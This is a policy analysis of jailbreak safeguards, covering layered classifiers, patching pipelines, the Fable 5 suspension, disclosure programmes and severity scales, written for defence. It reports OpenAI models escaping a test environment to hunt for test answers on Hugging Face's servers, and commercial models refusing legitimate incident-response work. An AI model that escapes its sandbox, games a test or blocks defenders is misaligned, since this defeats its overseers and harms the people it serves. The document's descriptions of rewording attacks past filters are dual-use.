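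Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the most direct test of combined safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards on each of two small, older open-weight models, using an automated search to find jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests against each safeguard separately. On the main model, they first ran the search several times with no safeguard. These runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

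Pairs of safeguards had correlations similar to that baseline, between 0.49 and 0.65 once the strongest safeguard was left out. The experiment could not show that any pair failed together more than two runs of the search did with no safeguard. The difficulty of getting the unprotected model to comply with each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation on the first model, but only 34% on the second, which refused more readily.

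Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards together. Without the strongest one, the other six together let through 57% of attempts on the main model, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The estimate was 47% when counting only the requests that had got past all six in separate tests. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would give about 14%, which is far too low because every rate already includes attempts that would have failed with no safeguard. On the second model, the six let through 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3% from the separate tests.

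The seven safeguards together also refused more harmless test requests than expected from testing each one separately, 83% rather than 60%. The unprotected model refused 8%. The model answered some harmless requests with any one safeguard in place but refused them with all seven.

The strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, provided most of the protection. It cut the main search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of search got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. These figures come from weak models and a single research system, so they are little evidence of how well leading companies' systems are protected. They show that a safeguard's strength against one attacker is a poor guide to its strength against another, and that separate tests can make a combination of safeguards look stronger than it is.

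The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test safeguards both individually and together. A company can do this with its own safeguards. But nobody controls all the parts of a distributed safeguard, so a full test would require the AI companies and outside institutions to agree on a joint exercise.

### Repeated attempts

The percentages so far are for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the three independent layers, where p is 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. For the layers with a shared blind spot, where p is about 5.1%, ten attempts give a 41% chance. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 50% in ten attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Under the formula, that corresponds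 to about 6.7% per attempt.

Attempts are rarely independent, and some requests get through much more easily than others. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested small variations of prompts that two older GPT-4-series models had refused, in more than 3,200 runs. The models refused over 94% of the time, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one variation that got through. Requests for text such as ransom notes got through more often, and requests for working malware never did.

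Using an average for p hides such differences. Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 12% of the time, so the average is 6%. After 20 attempts at each, 46% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, while the formula gives 71% if p is the average. But attackers learn from refusals, which raises p over repeated attempts.

A safeguard can also be measured by how much effort it takes to get past, not only by whether attackers eventually succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates this effort and compares it with the effort the AI would save them. If each attempt takes an hour and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 hours on average, which may be more time than the answer is worth. Anyone who copies a published method avoids most of that work.

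Companies can limit the number of attempts by banning users who keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a company bans a user after 20 attempts, the user has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban. But someone who can move on to nine other companies with the same rule gets 200 attempts and an 87% chance. The companies could restore the original limit only by sharing information about the people they ban.

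## Getting the same fix to every provider

When many companies must each repair their own safeguards against a published jailbreak, the steps are much the same for all of them, from confirming that the method works to making sure the repair reaches people who use the model through another company's product.

### From a confirmed method to a tested fix

A company first has to reproduce the method on its own model. Jailbreaks don't always work on every model, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so staff need to know how often the method works and what it gets the model to do.

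They then collect variants, because people who copy a jailbreak soon change its wording. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes this step at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that runs a guardrail (a filter between users and a model). Sangfor's defensive team finds new techniques through customer feedback, its own tests, research papers and security forums. For each technique, the team writes a description and adds at least 30 examples. One AI agent generates training data from this package, and a second agent uses the package to screen that data.

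The company can use this material to write a rule or retrain a classifier. A rule is quick to write and blocks requests that match a particular pattern. Retraining takes longer, but the classifier may also recognise wordings that nobody listed.

The company has to test the fix on both attacks and harmless requests. *Rapid Response* (2024), an early study of quick repairs, measured how well a fix stopped the observed method and variants the defenders had not seen. It also considered whether the fix made the system refuse ordinary users' requests. Unseen variants matter because a classifier can learn to recognise the examples it was trained on without learning what they have in common.

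The study assumed that a company can identify a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, which is difficult for a company that keeps no records. Anthropic said it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to research and repair jailbreaks.

Testing has to continue after the fix is in place. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a classifier that was never updated eventually became ineffective because jailbreaks evolved, though fairly slowly. A company that fixes its classifier only once may end up unprotected again.

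### Signatures, versions and shadow deployment

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the American technology company Cisco updates the guardrails it provides to businesses. Each night its system collects new research papers and security reports and gives each one a priority score:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T rates the attack technique, M the affected models, S the credibility of the source, and E how easy it is to carry out the attack and to build defences against it. The score runs from 0 to 5. Reports that score above a threshold go to a human analyst, and the rest go into an archive.

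Research preprints get a lower credibility rating because nobody has reviewed them. If a report's other ratings are all 4, lowering its source's rating from 4 to 1 lowers the report's score from 4 to 3. A method that works could therefore be archived because of where its finder published it.

For an urgent threat, an analyst writes a signature, a rule that looks for characteristic text. Cisco uses YARA for this, a tool originally developed to identify malicious software. Before releasing a signature, the company runs it on stored prompts and compares the results with those of the previous set of signatures to see which legitimate requests the new one would block. It then tests the whole guardrail on a large set of prompts and releases the signature to customers gradually.

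Meanwhile, the attack becomes training data for a better classifier. Retraining can change a classifier's behaviour in unexpected ways, so releasing the new version takes several days to weeks. Swanda and colleagues don't say how long a signature typically takes to release, only that the aim is to do it swiftly.

Cisco installs each new version beside the one customers are using, which it never edits. At first the new version runs as a shadow deployment, checking requests while the old one still decides what to block. Engineers can then see what the new version would have blocked. If the results are good, customers move over in stages, and they can return to the old version at once if something goes wrong. These precautions matter because faulty updates from security companies have broken customers' critical systems. Swanda and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's July 2024 update as one example.

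Signatures are probably the easiest part of a repair to share between companies, because a text pattern does not depend on the model behind the filter. Each recipient would still have to test the signature on its own users' requests, because a phrase that is rare in requests to a shopping assistant may be common in a tool for security researchers.

### How rewording defeats a narrow fix

A signature works only while attackers keep using the wording it matches. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested this with small mock chat services. One had a filter with eight text patterns typical of known attacks. In a first test with a fixed set of attacks, it stopped every jailbreak and every attempt to make the service reveal its hidden instructions.

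Maiorano then tried 60 attack prompts and had an AI model reword each one five times. The filter did much worse:

| Type of attack | Blocked in original wording | Blocked after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Revealing hidden instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| All five types tested | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

The filter missed 80% of the jailbreaks even before the rewording, so its perfect score in the first test depended mostly on which attacks that test included. The sample was small, and the filter's true catch rate for the original jailbreaks could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The filter was also much cruder than a trained classifier.

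Putting a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the filter did not change the block rates. But Maiorano counted only a set refusal phrase or an error code as a block, so the test may have missed refusals that were worded differently.

Maiorano also tested limits on the length and number of requests, and reports that rewording the attacks did not weaken these limits. But when requests came slowly enough to stay under the limit, the controls blocked none of the attacks, reworded or not. They can slow someone who tries hundreds of prompts but do little against someone who has copied one that works.

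### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is the best-documented repair of a leading model. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, after it and outside testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says Amazon reported the finding to the Commerce Department instead. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another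 subject, and then raised it with the treasury secretary. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed that the concern applied to all the leading models, including other companies'.

Officials contacted Anthropic the next day. A person at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

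The government blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the same report, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

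Anthropic disputed both points. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic described the method as narrow, essentially a request to review code and fix its flaws, and said the vulnerabilities it had exposed were minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

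Anthropic later tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. The same method might still have produced something more dangerous on a harder target.

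The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review before the order and that the law didn't require one.

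While both models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after evaluating what it called "diversion risks" in its letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day.

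The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests it flags. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the order.

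The 99% figure is for the specific technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic gave no separate figure for variants its classifier had not seen, and Maiorano's results show why one would be useful.

### What one company's fix achieves

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had said in June that other public models could do so without a jailbreak. The fix therefore probably did little to reduce anyone's ability to do what Amazon reported. Its main value may be a larger safety margin that makes it harder to get from borderline requests to the abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had.

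The order also applied to a single company. According to Harvard Law Review, it was an "is informed" licence requirement, a form of export control that the government can impose by writing to a specific company. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not match Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. However, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the government at first asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards.

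If a jailbreak unlocks something that only one model can do, that model's developer can provide most of the protection by itself until competitors catch up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, estimated how long this takes. For finding and validating vulnerabilities at a capable level, publicly available systems followed the first system within seven months, and open-weight models after about ten. At an expert level, the delays were about nine months and a year. Once other models catch up, their providers need the fix too, and it won't reach open-weight copies people have already downloaded.

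If other models already offer the same ability, a fix mainly stops people who don't bother to switch. Commey's model of open-weight release gives a way to weigh this benefit against the inconvenience to defenders. With everything else equal, default safeguards are worthwhile when

δm > βfd

Here m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. The term βd is the harm that defenders prevent by using the model, and f is the share of that benefit they lose because the safeguards hinder their work. With Commey's illustrative values of 0.62 for δ and 0.13 for f, safeguards are worthwhile if the harm from opportunistic misuse would exceed about 21% of the harm that defenders prevent.

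Easy substitutes would lower δ, because some of the people the safeguards stop would switch to them. If δ fell to 0.1 and f stayed the same, the safeguards would be justified only if opportunistic misuse did at least 1.3 times as much harm as defenders prevent. By this reasoning, a strict classifier is easier to justify when competitors have one too, provided defenders can still do their work.

### When safeguards block the defenders

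In July 2026, safeguards on leading commercial models blocked requests from the security team at Hugging Face, which runs the model repository. An AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend, and to work out what had happened, the team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. It tried the commercial models first, but their safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker", as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) put it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

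The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the team's company.

The intrusion came about two weeks after Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier, but Hugging Face did not say that this classifier caused the refusals. The June fix can't be the whole explanation, because requests to Opus also failed.

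The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing their hacking ability with its usual classifiers switched off, and that they had escaped the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. Stricter safeguards on public models would not have stopped this attack, and the existing ones slowed the response to it.

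Sacks took the incident as evidence that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but Willison also considered the incident the strongest case so far that unequal access to models is hurting security. But Hugging Face itself wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

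Installing the same fix at every provider could make it even harder for defenders to get help with legitimate work. When companies' classifiers make different mistakes, a defender can try another model after one refuses. If every provider uses the same rule, they will all refuse the same legitimate requests. The Hugging Face team got around the refusals only because a capable model without those safeguards was available, and attackers can use that model too.

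Companies can reduce the conflict by giving approved defenders a less restricted model. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but only after the intrusion. Approval is most useful before an emergency, and a defender who relies on several companies' models may need it from each.

### Resellers, integrators and slow repair downstream

A fix to a hosted model may not reach every product built on it. When Fable 5 came back, customers of the three clouds waited longer for it than Anthropic's own users. Product companies, or integrators, may not even know everywhere they use a model. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check model names and aliases, the rules that route requests between models, fallback settings and any other platforms where they get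 a model.

An integrator would need much the same inventory to confirm that a safeguard repair had reached its product. Fallback settings deserve particular attention because, if a product automatically sends refused requests to another company's model, a repair at the first company may just redirect the misuse to a model without the repair.

Repairs can be slow when each integrator has to make them. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including some software from AWS. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other programs, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later gave to an independent foundation. By late November 2026, developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had made public,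 but many of those it had reported privately remained unfixed.

Noa Hen, a co-founder of the firm, said that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP. Changing the standard would therefore not repair them, and each developer has to correct its own software. Users then have to install the corrected version. AWS published a bulletin about its flaw on 27 October advising users to upgrade, so anyone who ignored it presumably still had the flaw. Hen said that businesses receive so many warnings that "they can't fix it all". The firm's AI-assisted search for flaws took three days, but Hen expected corporate systems to need another three to five years to become resilient enough.

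These are ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks. Matthews does not give the dates of the private reports, so the length of the delay is unknown. The difference between the public and private flaws is also hard to interpret, because publicity may have hurried the developers, or Alt Security may have waited for a fix before publishing each flaw. Still, the case shows that a repair can stall among integrators even after they receive a private report.

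### Measuring an uneven repair

Suppose a published attack method works at 20 providers. Five fix it in 2 days, ten take 30 days, and five never fix it. After a week, 15 providers are still vulnerable. After a month, five are still vulnerable, a quarter of the 20.

The average time to fix can hide this because it leaves out the five providers that did nothing. For the 15 that finished, it is (5 × 2 + 10 × 30) / 15, or about 21 days. A better measure is the total number of days that providers were vulnerable to the method. Over the first 90 days, this is 5 × 2 + 10 × 30 + 5 × 90 = 760 provider-days out of a possible 1,800, or 42%. The total would fall by 150 if the ten slower providers halved their time to 15 days, and by 300 if the five that did nothing had blocked the method on day 30.

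The share of providers with the fix is also a poor measure of how many people they serve. If the five fastest handle 80% of requests and the five holdouts only 2%, 98% of requests go to a provider with the fix after a month. This is real progress against people who misuse whichever model they already have, but someone willing to look for the weakest provider can still use the method indefinitely.

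Companies would also have to agree on when a fix counts as finished. They could measure the time to fix from when a provider receives a report to when its safeguard passes a common test that includes unseen variants. For Fable 5, about 20 days passed between Jassy's call and the model's return. But the model was offline for most of that time, so the public could use the method for only a day or two after the call. Companies should therefore separately measure the time to fix, the time the public could use the method, and the time legitimate users were without the service.

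False positives need their own count because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day and 100 of them use the method. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and blocks 0.1% of harmless requests will stop 99 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are attacks. Providers should also report the false positive rate for defenders separately, since the average over all users could be very low even if security teams find the model useless.

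The hardest thing to measure is whether misuse moves elsewhere. Suppose weekly attempts fall from 1,000 to 100 at the providers that have applied the fix but rise by 800 at the others. The fix has then probably reduced the total by only 100 a week. Measuring this would require counts from the providers without the fix, and they may not be looking for the method. Nobody can count what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

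## Reporting a method to everyone affected and grading its severity

A provider can't repair its safeguards against an attack method until it learns of the method. Software companies and security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately and publishes after an agreed time for repair. AI companies have adopted only parts of this practice, and a report to one company rarely reaches the others.

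### Coordinated disclosure for software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in code that 30 companies have built into their products. The researcher reports it privately and accepts an embargo while the companies confirm and fix the flaw. When the embargo ends, the companies publish their fixes, and the researcher can describe the flaw and take credit for finding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that the traditional embargo lasts a few months and that the finder could still privately tell other affected companies during that time.

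The researcher may not know who all 30 companies are, and competitors may not want to deal with each other directly. A neutral coordinator can find the companies and manage the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. Using a coordinator also means no single company can suppress a report, because the coordinator and the other companies have it too.

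According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a reporter starts a case by submitting a form and gets a tracking number. The report stays pending while coordinators ask questions and decide whether to accept it. When a case involves several companies, they all work in one shared space on an online platform called VINCE. CERT/CC moved to this design because it lets the companies talk to each other directly, which is faster than having a coordinator moderate every exchange.

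Even in software, one report may not reach everyone who could act on it. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, will accept reports only through its own new platform after 17 November 2026, so a researcher who wants both organisations to act may have to file twice.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak may work only some of the time, so a company that tests a report too few times can wrongly conclude that it is false. If a method succeeds in 20% of attempts, five attempts will all fail 33% of the time. It takes 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A useful report therefore has to include how often the method worked and exactly which system it worked on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, give the example of Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and reaches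 users through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

Jailbreaks also lack a complete patch. A software company can usually fix the faulty code, and the embargo can end once the fix is ready. But a retrained classifier may still miss reworded versions of a jailbreak, and the repair never reaches open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. Because no one can tell when the flaw is gone, the parties have to agree in advance to end the embargo on a set date or when the repaired safeguard passes a specified test.

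Repair times vary more for AI systems than for most software. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* contrasts websites, whose owners can often install a fix quickly, with mobile phones, where a complex supply chain made consistent reporting and repair difficult. A hosted AI model resembles a website when its developer runs it, and a phone when it reaches users through cloud providers and integrators. One jailbreak can affect both kinds of service, and if the embargo is long enough for integrators to make their repairs, nobody may discuss the developer's fix until it ends, even if that fix was finished much earlier.

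Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI needed its own version of coordinated disclosure, covering more than security flaws. They described the reporting of harm from AI as largely ad hoc. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues, including Ghosh, judged that flaw reporting for AI was decades behind flaw reporting for software.

### What AI companies accept

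Many AI companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete reporting process, and most existing programmes require a broad confidentiality agreement.

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems in detail, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those of government and security bodies, and public databases of AI incidents. Four accept reports only about systems belonging to the company that runs them. Three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms have from 7 to 53 fields, and their categories differ so much that answers to one form don't translate easily to another. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first.

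Eight of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's and Google's, have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw is therefore left to report it to each organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

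Confidentiality agreements can make it risky for someone who finds a jailbreak to warn every affected company. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must first be accepted and sign an agreement, and the company then grades the finding against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks "outside of the Program without express consent", while OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then tell a second company whose model has the same weakness.

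As Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, the companies have a reason for secrecy, because someone could use a jailbreak to cause serious harm before it is fixed. An embargo also addresses that risk, and it has an end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has submitted such reports and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the terms they quote are the companies' own.

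Anthropic has shown that a company can accept reports without these restrictions. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from Anthropic's weapons programme to government pressure, not to how dangerous the subjects are. One could also argue that weapons knowledge justifies more secrecy than hacking, because defenders can repair software but not the human body's weakness to a toxin. That would support strict limits on what a researcher may publish, but not withholding the method from a second affected company.

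Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defensive techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a company can often block a known method quickly even though making a model resist untried methods takes long-term research. Google's reason would justify at most a longer embargo, because a company benefits from knowing what it has to fix even when the fix is slow.

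The buttons for marking an answer as unsafe or reporting it as illegal are a poor way to report an attack method because they leave no room to explain it. SpaceXAI gives researchers an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of legal liability makes some companies reluctant to acknowledge such reports.

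### One report for many recipients

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to open year-round reporting channels, publish their grading criteria, and write confidentiality agreements that allow researchers to share findings with governments and other affected companies. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, but the full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential. They also want companies to regularly use the Frontier Model Forum's existing information-sharing agreement.

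They propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, as a longer-term step. It would check who its reporters are, grade the severity of each finding, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also host shared data for training classifiers, so that companies would not each have to collect variants of the jailbreak. Participating developers would fund rewards for the finders, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each model took to fix.

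FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in mid-2026, already does a small part of this. Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations advised on its design. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the tool does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material is illegal in many places. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six are compulsory, and reporters can answer up to 30 to give more detail.

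The tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. When the reporter names an affected model, the tool suggests which developer, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report. The reporter chooses from these recipients or downloads the file and sends it themselves. By default, the tool stores nothing on its own servers. Longpre and colleagues note that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

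One possible recipient is CERT/CC's VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI security team review incoming reports. When warranted, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for software flaws, so that people know they are discussing the same one.

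This review may be more valuable than the automatic routing. The tool can suggest only the developers of models that the reporter names, and someone who finds a jailbreak in one model often hasn't tried it on others. Trying it may also break the other companies' terms of use, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. A coordinator with the companies' permission could run those tests.

For now, FLARE-AI is a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues reported at its launch in July 2026 that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit them to acting on reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They expect large organisations to connect their systems more easily than small ones, so the small hosts that nobody thinks to contact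 might still not receive reports.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If reporting becomes easier, companies will receive more reports and have to decide which to handle first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. No coordinator could negotiate an embargo for each. Developers currently grade reports by their own criteria, so a jailbreak that one company treats as trivial may be an emergency to another. Developers also have a reason to assign low severity grades, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

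Anthropic published a draft of a common scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable 5 returned. It has been developing the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for defensive use of Mythos. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and it has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
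- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

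Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak scores high on gain and low on ease if it produces work that would impress a professional hacker but only an expert in prompting can operate it. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker with the expertise to pick out the few answers that work could have done much of the job without the model.

An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the quantities they represent, which makes sense for harm that grows with both the number of possible attacks and the number of people able to carry them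 out. If the capability gain score is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is, because attackers gain nothing they didn't already have.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; or a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another unresolved one. A company could still keep the level down by choosing low scores on the axes at the start, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal that an independent expert hear appeals would remain useful.

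Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

A grade should therefore be dated, and a company should expect it to fall as competing models and open-weight models improve. The comparison with other tools also suits Anthropic's position in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic had said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, which would mean little or no capability gain on this scale. The comparison is a reasonable way to measure risk, but people outside the company should check it.

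Measuring gain against available tools could also understate severity when one method works on several companies' models. Suppose five equally capable models share the same weakness. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as tools an attacker already has, each will find no capability gain, and all five will record CJS-0 even though the method lets an attacker do something no ordinary tool can. To avoid this, assessors would have to compare what an attacker can do with the method to what the attacker could do if it worked on none of the five models. A shared coordinator could make that comparison more easily than five companies grading alone.

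### One finding on two scales

Hayum's analysis for CNAS, published in June 2026, proposed four axes for the US government to use in grading a jailbreak's severity. Universality is how widely the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to many prompts in several subjects. Depth is how long it lasts, from one exchange to a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can read a published prompt.

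The two scales can rate the same finding quite differently. Suppose a researcher privately reports a method that nobody else knows of. It makes a model answer almost any forbidden question in hacking and several other subjects, but it fails after one exchange. A beginner could use it, but the answers contain nothing that an attacker could not get from free tools.

| What the assessor asks | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | CNAS axes |
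|---|---|---|
| Does it add dangerous abilities? | Capability gain: 0, so scoring stops | Unlocks: lowest |
| How many kinds of request does it cover? | Breadth: not scored | Universality: highest |
| Does it last through a long task? | No axis | Depth: lowest |
| How easily does it lead to an attack? | Ease of weaponization: not scored | No axis |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability: not scored | Diffusion: lowest |
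| Overall result | CJS-0 | No formula for combining the axes |

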